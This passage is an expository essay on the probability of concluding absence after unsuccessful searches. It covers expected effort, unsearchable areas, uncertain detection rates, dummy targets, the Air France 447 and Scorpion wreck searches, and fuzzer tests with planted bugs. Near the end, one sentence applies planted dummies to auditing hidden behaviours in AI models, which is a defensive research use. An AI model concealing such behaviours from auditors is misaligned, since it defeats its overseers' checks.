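It also follows that no search can be expected, on average, to increase the searcher's confidence that the target is absent. The searcher in the example has an 81% chance of going from 80% confidence to 99% and a 19% chance of going from 80% to zero, so the average is still 80%. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the general rule that people can seek evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it. A developer who hires surveyors to show that a site has no protected frogs has to accept that they may find some.

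### Expected effort

The stopping time T is the longest that the search can last. A find ends it sooner, so the average is shorter. At time t the search is still going if the target is absent, which has probability 1 − p0, or if it is present but not yet found, which has probability p0 e^(−λt). Integrating the sum of these from 0 to T gives the expected effort:

expected effort = p0(1 − e^(−λT))/λ + (1 − p0)T

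The first term is the chance of a find divided by λ. In the second, each search for an absent target lasts the full time T. If we measure effort in units of 1/λ, the average time that an endless search would take to find a present target, then the numbers for a prior of 0.2 and a stopping point of 0.01 are

0.19 + 0.8 × 3.21 = 2.76

against a maximum of 3.21. At the bookcase this is an average of 28 minutes instead of 32. The saving is small because four searches in five have nothing to find, and these account for 93% of the expected effort.

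With other priors, the maximum and the average can be much further apart. For 99% confidence they are:

| Prior probability of presence | Maximum effort | Chance of a find | Expected effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 4.0% | 1.61 |
| 0.2 | 3.21 | 19.2% | 2.76 |
| 0.5 | 4.60 | 49.5% | 2.79 |
| 0.8 | 5.98 | 79.8% | 1.99 |

The maximum effort rises steadily with the prior, but the expected effort peaks at about 2.93, when the prior is roughly 0.34, and then falls. Someone who starts at 0.8 must be prepared to search for nearly twice as long as someone who starts at 0.2, but will search for less time on average because the target will probably turn up early. An organisation should budget for the maximum if it is planning one search, but can budget for close to the average per search if it is planning hundreds.

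Each extra target takes more effort to find as the standard of confidence rises. In 1,000 searches, each with a prior probability of 0.2 that the target is present, stopping at 95% confidence of absence finds 158 targets, using an average of about 9 units of effort per target. Continuing to 99% finds another 34, at about 40 units each, and continuing to 99.9% finds another 7, at about 255 units each. If each search were for a book in a separate bookcase and a unit of effort took ten minutes, finding each book would take about an hour and a half at 95%, and each extra book would take nearly seven hours at 99% and more than 42 hours at 99.9%.

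## What if part of the space is searched lightly or not at all?

The budgets in the last section assume that a search covers every place equally well, which few real searches do. Let πᵢ be the probability that a present target is in place i, and let zᵢ be the coverage there. The search misses a target in place i with probability e^(−zᵢ), so the miss probability for the whole search is an average over places, weighted by how likely each is to hold the target:

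M = Σ πᵢ e^(−zᵢ)

The πᵢ add up to 1 because they describe where the target is if it exists. The prior probability that it exists is still p0, and Bayes' rule turns M into a probability of presence as before.

Suppose the prior probability that a bay contains a wreck is 0.2, and the wreck would be equally likely to lie in the western or eastern half. Searching both halves to a coverage of 3.21 gives an M of 0.04 and 99% confidence in absence. If the searchers instead cover the west to 5.42 and the east to 1, the average coverage is still 3.21, but M is 0.19 and confidence is 95.6%. Almost all of that M comes from the east. Another unit of coverage there would lower M by 0.116, about 80 times as much as the 0.0014 from another unit in the west.

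The value of a little more coverage in place i is πᵢe^(−zᵢ), the probability that the target, if present, is there and the search has missed it so far. This value shrinks by a factor of e with each unit of coverage, so more effort on a well-searched place adds almost nothing, however likely the target was to be there at the start.

Small gaps can therefore account for much of the chance of a miss. In spring 2010 a towed US Navy sonar covered 1,900 square kilometres of seabed in the hunt for the Air France aircraft. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2019), in *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, put the chance of detecting wreckage at 0.90 in the 1,743 square kilometres that the operators trusted most, 0.10 on ridges and 0.50 in the rest. If a wreck were equally likely to be anywhere in the area, the 8% of seabed with poor images would account for between 31%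 and 45% of the miss probability, depending on how much of it was ridge. (Underwater vehicles later went back over the two worst patches.)

### The unreachable share

Some places stay at zero coverage however long the search lasts. The unreachable share, u, is the probability that a present target lies in such a place, or is of a kind that the search cannot detect. If everything else gets coverage z, then

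M = u + (1 − u)e^(−z)

More searching shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first alone, so M never falls below u. Putting M = u into Bayes' rule gives a floor for the probability of presence:

lowest possible p = p0 u / (1 − p0 + p0 u)

With a prior of 0.2 and an unreachable share of 0.1, the floor is 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%. No budget reaches 98% confidence in absence.

| Coverage z of the reachable part | Confidence in absence, u = 0 | u = 0.1 |
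|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 97.6% |

The two searches look much alike for the first unit or two of coverage, so early progress gives little indication of where the ceiling is. Near the ceiling, even small gains in confidence take a lot of effort. Going from 97% to 97.5% confidence takes 0.19 units of coverage if the whole space is reachable and 2.2 units if a tenth of it is not.

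To reach a given level of confidence, a searcher has to keep u below the miss probability that level requires. With a prior of 0.2, 99% confidence is possible only if u is under 4%, and 99.9% only if it is under 0.4%. With a prior of 0.8, the limit for 99% is 0.25%. These are shares of probability, which can differ a lot from shares of space. A locked room may take up a twentieth of a house and still be the most likely place for something its owner wanted to hide.

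As the search continues without success, the target, if present, becomes more likely to be unreachable. In the example, that probability rises from 10% at the start to 69% at a coverage of 3. At that point, switching to a different method helps more than continuing with the old one. If a second method would find just half of the unreachable targets, using it then would raise confidence from 96.5% to 97.7%, which is more than the old method could give with any amount of effort.

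A sensor can have the same kind of limit everywhere. In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, Hong (2026) gives an example in which the detection probability after effort y is c(1 − e^(−y)), with c less than 1. Even unlimited effort finds a target only with probability c, so the unreachable share is 1 − c even though every place can be searched.

### When the best plan is slower than exponential

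Even if searchers can reach every place and spread their effort as well as possible, M can fall more slowly than the exponential law predicts when the target might be far from where they expect it.

A common starting point at sea is a last known position, with a probability that falls off around it in a bell shape, equally in all directions. Statisticians call this a circular normal distribution, and its standard deviation σ measures how wide the bell is. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, sets out the best plan for this case, which gives the highest chance of detection at every moment and so remains the best if the money runs out early. The searchers start at the centre, then keep widening the circle they search while adding coverage inside it. At distance r from the centre, the coverage is x − r²/(2σ²) until this reaches zero, and beyond that they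 do not search at all. The number x grows with the square root of effort. (If effort is the area swept, x² is that area divided by πσ².)

The miss probability under this plan is

M = (1 + x)e^(−x)

M, the probability that the search misses a present target, is the sum of e^(−x), the probability that the target lies outside the searched circle, and xe^(−x), the probability that it lies inside but the searchers miss it. M falls to 0.1 when x is 3.89 and to 0.01 when x is 6.64. Because effort is proportional to x squared, reaching 0.01 takes 2.9 times as much effort as reaching 0.1, compared with twice as much under the simple exponential law.

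From a prior of 0.2, the effort needed for each level of confidence, relative to that for 95%, is:

| Confidence in absence | Exponential law | Best plan for a bell-shaped prior |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 99.9% | 3.5 | 6.9 |

Extra effort is needed because, to lower M further, searchers have to add coverage where they have already looked and extend the search outward into a growing ring of sea where the target is increasingly unlikely to be. The extra effort is greater when the probability falls off more gradually. Hong's other example is a sunken ship that currents may have carried north or east, with a probability that falls exponentially in both directions. In that case, the relevant quantity grows only with the cube root of effort, and going from an M of 0.1 to 0.01 takes 3.9 times the effort.

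Because these are the best plans, no other way of allocating the same effort gives a lower M. An effort budget based on the exponential law will be too small for this sort of target, and the shortfall grows with the confidence required.

### Doubt about existence does not change where to look

Search planners developed these plans for targets that certainly exist, but the plans also work for targets that may not exist. Stone and colleagues write the chance of success as a sum over cells. Each term is the probability that the target is in the cell multiplied by the chance that the effort spent there would detect it. If the target exists only with probability p0, every term is multiplied by p0, and so is the total, so an allocation that gave the highest total before still does.

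If the wreck is in the bay, the even search finds it 96% of the time and the lopsided search 81%. With a prior of 0.2, their overall chances of finding it are 19% and 16%. With a prior of 0.9, they are 86% and 73%. The even search is better by the same ratio in both cases. Likewise, an unreachable share doesn't change the best allocation, because it reduces the chance of success by the same proportion for every way of searching the reachable part.

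The prior does affect when to stop. Two searchers who share a bell-shaped map of where the target would be, but have priors of 0.2 and 0.9 that it exists, should look in the same places in the same order. To reach 99% confidence that the target is absent, the second must search 3.3 times as long as the first. If they instead decide when to stop by comparing costs and benefits, the decision depends on the chance that the next hour of searching finds the target. That chance is proportional to the current probability that the target is present, so it is lower for the searcher who thinks the target is less likely to exist.

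### The silent beacons of Air France 447

In the search for the Air France aircraft, part of the unreachable share was the possibility that the wreck's beacons were silent. Each of the two flight recorders had a beacon, and ships towed hydrophones along the planned flight path to listen for them. The earlier figure of 77% for the chance of hearing a beacon within range combined several assumptions. Stone and colleagues gave the hydrophones a 0.9 chance of picking up a working beacon within 1,730 metres to the side of their track, and gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. The chance of hearing at least one beacon was 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they always survived or failed together. The analysts gave the first case a weight of a quarter and the second three quarters, which makes 0.77.

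On the same assumptions, there was a 0.16 probability that both beacons were dead, in which case this method could not have found the wreck. That made up about 70% of the 0.23 probability of missing a wreck within range, so sweeping the same water again could have reduced only the other 30%.

The beacon search had a 0.41 chance of success, according to the companion paper by Stone and colleagues. If the 0.77 chance of detection applied throughout the area the ships swept, that area held about 53% of the probability before the search and 21% after the ships heard nothing. The difference moved to water where the ships had not listened. But if the beacons were dead, the ships could not have heard them anywhere, and the swept area should have kept its 53%.

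By May 2010, after two sonar searches, the combined chance of success had reached 0.58, or 0.29 without the beacon search. Nobody doubted that the wreck was in the circle. But for someone who started from even odds, a failed search with a 0.58 chance of success would have lowered the probability that it was there to 30%, and one with a 0.29 chance would have lowered it only to 42%.

The French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, had also relied on the beacons. Its *Sea Search Operations* (2012) records that after 31 days it counted 22,000 square kilometres as explored, 76% of the planned zone. It then graded the reliability of the equipment used in each part of the zone, assuming that the beacons worked. Before the 2011 search, the BEA allowed for the possibility that they had not. The new search began at the centre of the circle and skipped only the areas that sonar had already covered.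 It found the wreck within about a week, 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position, in a grid square where the hydrophones had listened. On two successive days in June 2009, a hydrophone had passed roughly 2,350 and 2,000 metres from the beacon that was later recovered, in theory close enough for an operator to hear it.

Nobody has fully settled why the ships heard nothing. Stone and colleagues conclude that the crash damaged the beacons. The BEA is more cautious. The recovered beacon did not transmit normally even with a new battery, but it was tested more than two years after the crash, and the test could not show what condition it had been in at first. Searchers never found the other beacon. Stone and colleagues had drawn a second map that assumed silent beacons, and the wreck lay in one of its high-probability areas. They now think it would have been better to include both the wreck's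 position and the beacons' failure in a single calculation. This is an example of the wider problem of not knowing how good a sensor is.

### Subjective and true detection probability

The weights πᵢ are judgements, so M depends on a map that may be wrong. Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, distinguishes a plan's subjective detection probability from its true one. The subjective probability is 1 − M, the chance of detection averaged over the searchers' map. The true probability is the chance of detection at the target's actual location, which depends only on how well they searched there.

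The two are equal if the map is uniform and the sensor works equally well everywhere, because the best plan then covers every place alike. With a bell-shaped map they can differ greatly. The table gives the true probability of missing a target at various distances from the centre, for searchers who follow the best plan until their own M is 0.1 or 0.01.

| Distance of target from centre | True miss probability when M = 0.1 | When M = 0.01 |
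|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 1σ | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| 2σ | 15% | 1.0% |
| 2.5σ | 47% | 3.0% |
| 3σ | 100% | 12% |
| 4σ | 100% | 100% |

This spread is harmless if the map is right, because only about 1% of targets lie beyond 3σ. M is then the correct average to use in Bayes' rule. A map that is too narrow makes searchers overconfident. According to a formula in Hong, if they plan for a bell curve half as wide as the real one, the true miss probability is 0.50 when they believe M is 0.1, and 0.25 when they believe it is 0.01. In the second case, with a prior of 0.2 that the target is present, they would report 99.7% confidence in absence when they should have 94%.

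Hong's main result in the 2025 paper is that, under mild conditions, for any map the searchers choose, another map would have led to a plan with a higher true detection probability at every moment. The better map puts more weight on the target's actual position, so nobody can draw it on purpose without knowing that position. The paper left open whether some plan always maximises the true detection probability. The 2026 paper shows that such a plan would have to spend all its effort at the target's location from the start, so searchers cannot construct it. Hong does not regard this as a fault in the standard method.

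The Air France analysts had to combine maps that conflicted. They averaged them before planning the search, which is the usual approach. Searchers could instead work out the best plan for each map and average the plans. Averaging the maps always gives a subjective detection probability at least as high, but in a two-cell example from Hong, averaging the plans gives a higher true detection probability. The example puts the target in the cell that the more heavily weighted map favours. If the target is in the other cell, averaging the maps does better, so the example is weak evidence for changing the usual approach.

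Hong proves that the true and subjective detection probabilities of the best plan both approach 1 as effort grows, if the target lies somewhere in the area the searchers consider possible and enough effort at any spot makes detection there almost certain. These conditions exclude cases where the target may be somewhere the search can't reach. If the target is outside the assumed area, the true detection probability stays at zero however long the search lasts, while the subjective probability climbs towards 1. Hong says that the first model for the search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, had this defect because of bad information.

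Even when both conditions hold, the two miss probabilities can keep a fixed ratio as they shrink. Suppose a target is in one of two cells of equal size, and the searchers give the first a probability of two thirds. Once they are searching both cells, the best plan always keeps coverage 0.69 higher in the first. If the target is in the second, the true miss probability is 1.5 times M from then on. The difference between the two probabilities shrinks toward zero, but the odds that the target is present depend on their ratio.

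If a target may not exist, its true detection probability is hypothetical, because there may be no position at which to evaluate it. Searchers who find nothing can still report the coverage of each place and list the places and kinds of target that their search could not reach. Readers who disagree with the searchers' map can then calculate M using their own map.

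## What if nobody knows how well the search works?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the searcher knows the detection rate λ. For a new sensor, a rough sea or an untried method, λ is a guess. A null result could then mean that the target is absent or that the search is weak, and by Bayes' rule it raises the probability of each.

Suppose the prior probability of presence is 0.2. The search is equally likely to be strong, in which case it misses 10% of present targets, or weak, in which case it misses 90%. Out of 1,000 such searches, 900 find nothing, and they divide as follows:

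| | Strong search | Weak search |
|---|---|---|
| Target present but missed | 10 | 90 |
| Target absent | 400 | 400 |

The target is present in 100 of the 900, so the probability that it is present has fallen from 20% to 11%. The search was weak in 490 of them, so the probability of a weak search has risen only from 50% to 54%. This searcher learns mostly about the target. Someone who began with a 90% probability of presence would learn mostly about the search, because the probability of presence would fall only to 82% while the probability of a weak search would rise from 50% to 83%.

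After the null result, the target's presence and the strength of the search are no longer independent. If engineers tested the equipment and found that the search had been strong, the first searcher's probability of presence would drop from 11% to 2.4%. If they found that the search had been weak, the probability would rise to 18%.

In the Air France search, aircraft and ships looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. Stone and colleagues, who analysed the search, thought such a long failure unlikely if it had worked as they assumed, so they gave a probability of 0.7 that it had been ineffective for unknown reasons. A possible crash site therefore kept 70% of its weight even if an effective search would certainly have seen debris from a crash there.

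Bayes' rule can turn a 10% initial chance that a search was ineffective into a figure like 0.7 once the search fails. If an effective search would have missed all the debris 5% of the time, the probability that the search was ineffective rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%. But the analysts used 0.7 as the starting weight in their update for this same failure. If they chose 0.7 because of the failure, they counted it against the search twice, and the map changed less than it should have.

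Stone (2014) points out in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that calculating wreck position and beacon failure jointly, as the analysts later preferred, would also have given a probability that the beacons had failed. With the analysts' figures, that probability rises from 16% before the ships listened to about 27% afterwards. The rise is modest because the wreck could easily have been outside the area where the ships listened.

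### The lesson of the Scorpion

Search analysts had met the problem in 1968, when the US Navy lost the submarine Scorpion in May and did not find the wreck until October. Samuelson reports that the sensors were poor, especially the side-looking sonar, and that the team had trouble navigating the sled it towed through the water. Only a camera worked well, and it had a short range. *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion* (Richardson and Stone, 1971) reports that the wreck lay within 260 yards of the grid cell with the highest prior probability. The probability map had been nearly right from the start, so the months of failure probably had more to do with the equipment.

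Kishi and Tatsuno credit this search with showing that analysts must allow for uncertainty about their sensors. They cite a memo that E. P. Loane wrote for its technical advisers on how to revise a sensor's estimated effectiveness after an unsuccessful search. The idea was older, and Tatsuno and Kisi trace it to a 1956 paper by Koopman.

In *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, Richardson and Belkin (1972) worked out the theory for a sensor whose sweep width (the width of the strip it effectively searches) is fixed but unknown. They described the searcher's beliefs about this width with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over the positive numbers. They then derived the best search plan, the updated beliefs about both target and sensor, and a rule for when to stop searching.

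Doubt about the sensor changes where to look, but doubt about whether the target exists doesn't. When the map of the target's likely location is bell-shaped, the best plan searches a widening circle. *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans* shows that more uncertainty about the sensor makes the circle widen faster at first, and slower only after the search has failed for some time. This corrects an earlier claim by Richardson and Belkin that more uncertainty slows the widening. Early on, a second look at the centre is a poor use of effort, because a good sensor probably cleared it on the first look and a bad one will achieve little on the second. After a long failure the sensor is probably bad, so the centre is far from cleared and deserves more looks.

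### A power law instead of an exponential

When the rate is uncertain, the miss probability M is the average of e^(−λt) over the searcher's beliefs about λ. If f(λ) is the density that describes those beliefs, then

M(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) f(λ) dλ

The gamma density has a shape α and a parameter β measured in units of effort:

f(λ) = β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) / Γ(α)

Here Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean rate is α/β. Roughly, α acts like the number of past finds and β like the hours they took, so a larger α with the same mean describes a searcher with more experience of the sensor.

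Multiplying the density by e^(−λt) changes e^(−βλ) to e^(−(β+t)λ) and leaves the rest alone. The integral is therefore the same as the one that makes the density total 1, with β + t in place of β, which gives

M(t) = β^α / (β + t)^α = (1 + t/β)^(−α)

This is a power law, so each tenfold cut in M requires multiplying β + t by 10^(1/α), which is 1.8 when α is 4, 3.2 when α is 2 and 10 when α is 1. Under the exponential law, each tenfold cut takes the same additional effort.

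Setting M to the value required at the stopping point and solving for t gives the stopping time that Kishi and Tatsuno use. The table shows the effort needed from a prior of 0.2 when the mean rate is 1. Its second column gives the middle 90% range of the searcher's beliefs about the rate.

| Beliefs about the rate | 90% range | Effort for 95% confidence | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
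| Known exactly | 1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| α = 4 | 0.34 to 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| α = 2 | 0.18 to 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.0 | 29.6 |
| α = 1 | 0.05 to 3.0 | 3.8 | 23.8 | 249 |

In the earlier bookcase example, where a unit of effort is ten minutes, reaching 99% confidence takes 32 minutes if the searcher knows the rate, 80 minutes if α is 2, and about four hours if α is 1.

Uncertainty about the rate adds little to the effort needed for 95% confidence but a great deal to the effort needed for 99.9%. With an α of 2, a searcher who reaches 99% after 8 units of effort has an M of 0.04. If the rate were known to be 1, M would be only 0.0003 after the same effort. Nearly all the remaining chance of a miss comes from the possibility that the rate is well below its mean.

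The miss probability averaged over the possible rates is always at least as large as the miss probability at the average rate, so a searcher who plugs in a best estimate of λ will be overconfident. Someone who treats the rate as certainly 1 and stops after 3.2 units of effort would report 99% confidence in absence. The correct figure is 97.7% with an α of 4, 96.4% with an α of 2 and 94.4% with an α of 1.

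Stone and colleagues found from experience that manufacturers' specifications and operators' estimates tend to be optimistic, so they capped their sensor detection probabilities at 0.9 as a crude correction.

### What happens to the estimated rate

A searcher who has found nothing after effort t, and who assumes that the target is present, should lower the estimate of the detection rate. The updated beliefs are again a gamma distribution with β + t in place of β, so the estimated rate is

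α / (β + t)

With an α of 2, the estimate falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 after 2 units of effort and 0.2 after 8. The log-odds of presence fall at a rate equal to this estimate, so they follow a curve that keeps flattening instead of the straight line they followed under a known rate. Each further hour of failure lowers the estimate of how well the search works, and so adds less evidence of absence than the hour before.

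If the target is absent, the search was bound to find nothing, so the null result carries no information about λ and the estimate stays at 1. The searcher's overall estimate is the average of the estimates for presence and absence, weighted by the current probability of each. Someone who began with a 0.2 probability of presence and is now 99% confident of absence should estimate λ at 0.99, almost unchanged. Someone certain that the target was there should estimate it at 0.2. Two people can therefore watch the same failed search, reason correctly, and reach very different opinions of the equipment.

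The chance of finding the target in the next moment is the probability that it is present times the detection rate expected if it is. Tatsuno and Kisi prove that this product never rises during an unsuccessful random search, whatever the searcher believes about λ. A searcher who stops because another hour is not worth the cost therefore has no reason to resume unless the costs change or new information arrives.

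### Why very low rates matter most

Richardson and Belkin's gamma distribution is mathematically convenient, and real beliefs need not have that shape. But the power law depends only on how much probability the distribution places close to zero.

The clearest data on varying success rates come from *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which studied language models that attempt the same mathematics problem many times and succeed if any attempt is correct. On each of 128 problems, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as it should for independent tries. The average over all the problems fell more slowly, as a power law. The chance of failure on easy problems soon approached zero, so after many attempts the average came almost entirely from problems that the model hardly ever solves.

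In a search, the average is over the searcher's beliefs about a single unknown rate instead of over many problems with different rates, but the calculation is the same. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for a large number of attempts, the average probability of failing every attempt falls as a power law with exponent b if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to the rate raised to b − 1. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The gamma density has this form, with b equal to α. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the power law for any distribution of difficulty that behaves this way near zero.

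If the searcher can rule out rates below some minimum, M again declines roughly exponentially, at that minimum rate. If there is some chance that the rate is exactly zero, M levels off at the floor set by undetectable targets.

High confidence therefore depends on the searcher's beliefs about very low detection probabilities, which have the least data behind them. Schaeffer and colleagues note that sampling cannot measure a problem's success rate if it is much smaller than one divided by the number of samples. They can count the problems in that range, but have to fit a curve to estimate how the rates are spread within it. Similarly, someone who has tested a sensor 20 times can tell a detection probability of 0.5 from one of 0.9, but cannot tell 0.01 from 0.001.

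### Repeating one method

When a search's quality is unknown, repeating it lowers the probability of presence less than you would calculate by multiplying the average miss probabilities. In the first example, one run misses a present target half the time on average. Two strong runs both miss it with probability 0.01 and two weak runs with probability 0.81, for an average of 0.41. This lowers the probability of presence from 20% to 9.3%. Multiplying the averages would give a miss probability of 0.25 and lower the probability of presence to 5.9%.

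The runs are independent only if we already know how good the method is. When we don't, a failed run makes it more likely that the method is weak, and so more likely that the next run will fail too. For example, someone who remembers a book as red will miss a copy rebound in blue on every scan of the shelves, however carefully they look. We should therefore multiply the miss probabilities separately for each possible quality of the method, then average the results. Averaging before multiplying always overstates the evidence for absence when runs share an unknown quality.

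The gap widens with the number of runs. The next table uses a gamma distribution with α = 2 and a mean rate of 1, and one unit of effort per run.

| Runs | M if each run had its own unknown rate | M if all runs share one unknown rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.028 |

Someone who multiplied the miss probabilities of ten runs would believe that the search misses only one in 3,300 targets that are present. The true figure is one in 36. If the prior probability that the target is present is 20%, the first figure reduces it to less than 0.01%, and the second reduces it to 0.7%.

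Using two methods instead of one lowers the chance of missing the target if they fail for unrelated reasons. If the methods are equally good on average, five runs of each have a miss probability of 0.082 × 0.082, or 0.0067, about a quarter of that for ten runs of one. A somewhat worse second method can still be the better use of the remaining time, because its chance of success doesn't depend on why the first failed.

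The beacon search shows how easy this error is to make. Ships listened along both north–south and east–west lines, so some places were within range of more than one path. Stone and colleagues describe multiplying a position's failure probability by 0.23 for a path that came within range. If they did this once for each path, a place covered by two paths would have kept 0.23², or 5%, of its weight. But a second pass could not reduce the part of the 0.23 that came from dead beacons. If we instead average over the state of the beacons and treat the hydrophones' own misses as independent, the place keeps about 17%. A joint calculation, as Stone recommends, would have accounted for the possibility of dead beacons automatically.

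### Scattering dummies

Kishi and Tatsuno proposed measuring the search while it is under way. Before starting, the searcher scatters n dummies at random over the area, each with the "same signal characteristics" as the real target. The searcher then looks for the target and the dummies together, counts each dummy found, and puts it back so that its position is again unknown. Because the dummies are certainly there, the rate at which they are found shows how well the search works.

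After time t, the searcher has in effect had nt hours of practice at finding a single known object, with k finds. These add to the earlier experience that α and β represent, so α becomes α + k and β becomes β + nt. Putting the new values into the power law gives the factor by which the null result has multiplied the odds of presence:

M = (1 + t/(β + nt))^(−(α + k))

For a given time, more finds make M smaller. Finding a dummy is evidence that the real target is absent, because it suggests that the search would have found the target too if it were there. Kishi and Tatsuno prove that this holds for any prior beliefs about the rate.

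Their stopping rule sets a time limit for each possible number of finds. The limits below are for one dummy, a prior of 0.2, an α of 2, a mean rate of 1 and a target of 99% confidence.

| Dummy finds so far | Stop at time |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | Never |
| 3 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.9 |

A searcher who has found the dummy four times by time 3 should continue until 4.8. A fifth find at 3.5 would lower the limit to 2.8, which has already passed, so the search would end at once. Without a dummy, the searcher would have to continue until 8.0 unless the target turned up.

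If the searcher finds the dummy too few times, the stopping time is infinite. With no finds at all, M falls toward 0.25 over time but never below it, so confidence that the target is absent cannot exceed 94%. Failing to find the target is weak evidence of its absence when the same search keeps missing a dummy that is known to be there.

Dummies also restore the exponential decline. If searchers find dummies at the expected rate, nλt of them by time t, the formula becomes roughly e^(−cλt) for large t, where c is n ln(1 + 1/n). For one dummy c is 0.69, for two it is 0.81 and for ten 0.95. The first dummy provides most of the increase in c, which fits Kishi and Tatsuno's numerical finding that adding more improves the search only slightly.

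### How much dummies save

Kishi and Tatsuno compared searches with and without a dummy, giving both the same overall chance of finding the target and a prior of 0.5. With an α of 2, both took about the same time on average when they had to find 95% of present targets. At 99%, the search without a dummy took about 1.5 times as long, and at 99.9% about three times. When the searcher already knew the rate to within about 20%, the dummy made almost no difference even at 99.9%. Below 95%, the dummy made the search slightly slower, which seems odd because the rule uses more information. Kishi and Tatsuno explain that they had not designed the rule to minimise the expected time.

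Tatsuno and Kisi's sequel chose the stopping times to do so. With the same prior of 0.5 and an α of 2, and a time unit in which the mean rate is 2, it gives these expected durations:

| Chance of finding the target | Share of present targets found | Expected time without dummies | With dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4993 | 99.9% | 13.26 | 4.27 |
| 0.4930 | 98.6% | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| 0.4862 | 97.2% | 2.92 | 2.19 |
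| 0.4357 | 87.1% | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 0.2335 | 46.7% | 0.320 | 0.315 |

Dummies cut the expected time by two thirds in the top row and by less than 2% in the bottom one. Without them, a searcher always has to search for a long time in case the rate is very low, but with them the searcher can stop early when the search is evidently working. Dummies save little time if the requirement is low, because the search will be short anyway.

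When α is 4, meaning the searcher starts out knowing more, one dummy saves 24% at a detection probability of 0.4977, and two save 30% at 0.4980. Kishi and Tatsuno recommend dummies when the sensor's quality is quite uncertain and the object is too valuable to miss.

These figures leave out the time and labour needed to retrieve a dummy from the seabed and lose it again, as Kishi and Tatsuno concede. The sequel includes a fixed cost for each restoration in a second model, in which the searcher weighs the value of the target against the cost of searching. In that model, finding a dummy makes the target less likely to be present, which is a reason to stop, but it also raises the estimated detection rate, which is a reason to continue. The simple rule of stopping when another moment of searching isn't worth its cost is therefore optimal only under certain conditions.

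Objects already in the search area can sometimes serve as dummy targets. During the August 2009 sonar search for the Air France wreck, the operators picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, and Stone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the sonar was working well. This was a demanding test, because a drum is harder to detect than a field of wreckage. Nobody knew how many drums were down there, though. Chance finds can show that a sensor works, but its detection rate can't be calculated from them without knowing how many objects it missed.

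### When dummies are easier to find than the target

The method depends on dummies being as detectable as the real target. If the target's detection rate is half that of the dummies, a searcher who calculates 99% confidence should have only 95%. If it is a tenth, the correct figure is 85%, barely above the starting 80%. Adding dummies doesn't help, because they make the estimate of their own detection rate more precise but give no information about the ratio between that rate and the target's. When that ratio is unknown, M is again an average over possible rates, and high confidence again takes much more searching.

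If searchers had put a working test beacon on the Atlantic seabed, the ships would probably have heard it, and the analysts would have become more confident that the wreck was not where the ships had listened. But the test would have checked only the hydrophones, and the trouble was most likely in the aircraft's beacons.

Software engineers have measured the problem directly. They use programs called fuzzers, which look for bugs by feeding other software huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Because known real bugs are scarce, researchers often test fuzzers on bugs they have planted. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 target programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the targets also contained 50 publicly reported real bugs in total. In those three, the fuzzers together found 155 of the 204 planted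 bugs and none of the real ones.

Someone who took the planted bugs as a guide would put the miss probability at 0.24, and would lower a 20% probability that a program contains a certain bug to about 6% after a null result. Finding none of 50 real bugs suggests a miss probability of at least 0.94, which leaves the 20% at 19% or more. (This treats the 50 bugs as independent, which is generous for bugs in only three programs.)

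Bundt and colleagues attributed much of the difference to where the bugs were. Planting tools tend to put bugs close to a program's main path, the code that fuzzers reach most easily, whereas real bugs lie further away. Many planted bugs also depended on a simple comparison between part of the input and a fixed value, which fuzzers can satisfy with standard tricks. Newer versions of the main planting tool make bugs that are harder to find, but still significantly easier to find than the real ones.

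Dummies that are harder to find than the target do less harm than dummies that are easier to find. The searcher underestimates how well the search works and continues for longer than necessary, but doesn't become overconfident. So when nobody knows how detectable the target is, as with hidden behaviours in AI models, it is safer to plant dummies that are hard to find.

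## How do pest control, animal health and software testing decide that absence is established?

Some searchers have to declare the target absent and act on that conclusion. A conservation agency stops trapping rats on an island, a country keeps strict border rules for dogs because it has no fox tapeworm, and a regulator accepts the software that shuts down a reactor. People in these fields have had to decide how much unsuccessful searching is enough, and what they may then claim.

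### Stopping when the search no longer pays

The budgets worked out earlier take the stopping point, such as a 1% probability of presence, as given. Costs can supply it. As before, a small extra effort dt finds the target with probability λp dt. If a find is worth V and a unit of effort costs c, the extra effort brings in λpV dt on average and costs c dt. Tatsuno and Kisi prove that the searcher should continue while the gain is larger and stop when

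λpV = c

The proof assumes that the value of a find never rises and the cost of searching never falls. If λpV is below c at the start, the searcher should not begin. When the detection rate is uncertain, λ is its current average, assuming that the target is present.

Solving for p gives the stopping point:

p = (c/λ) / V

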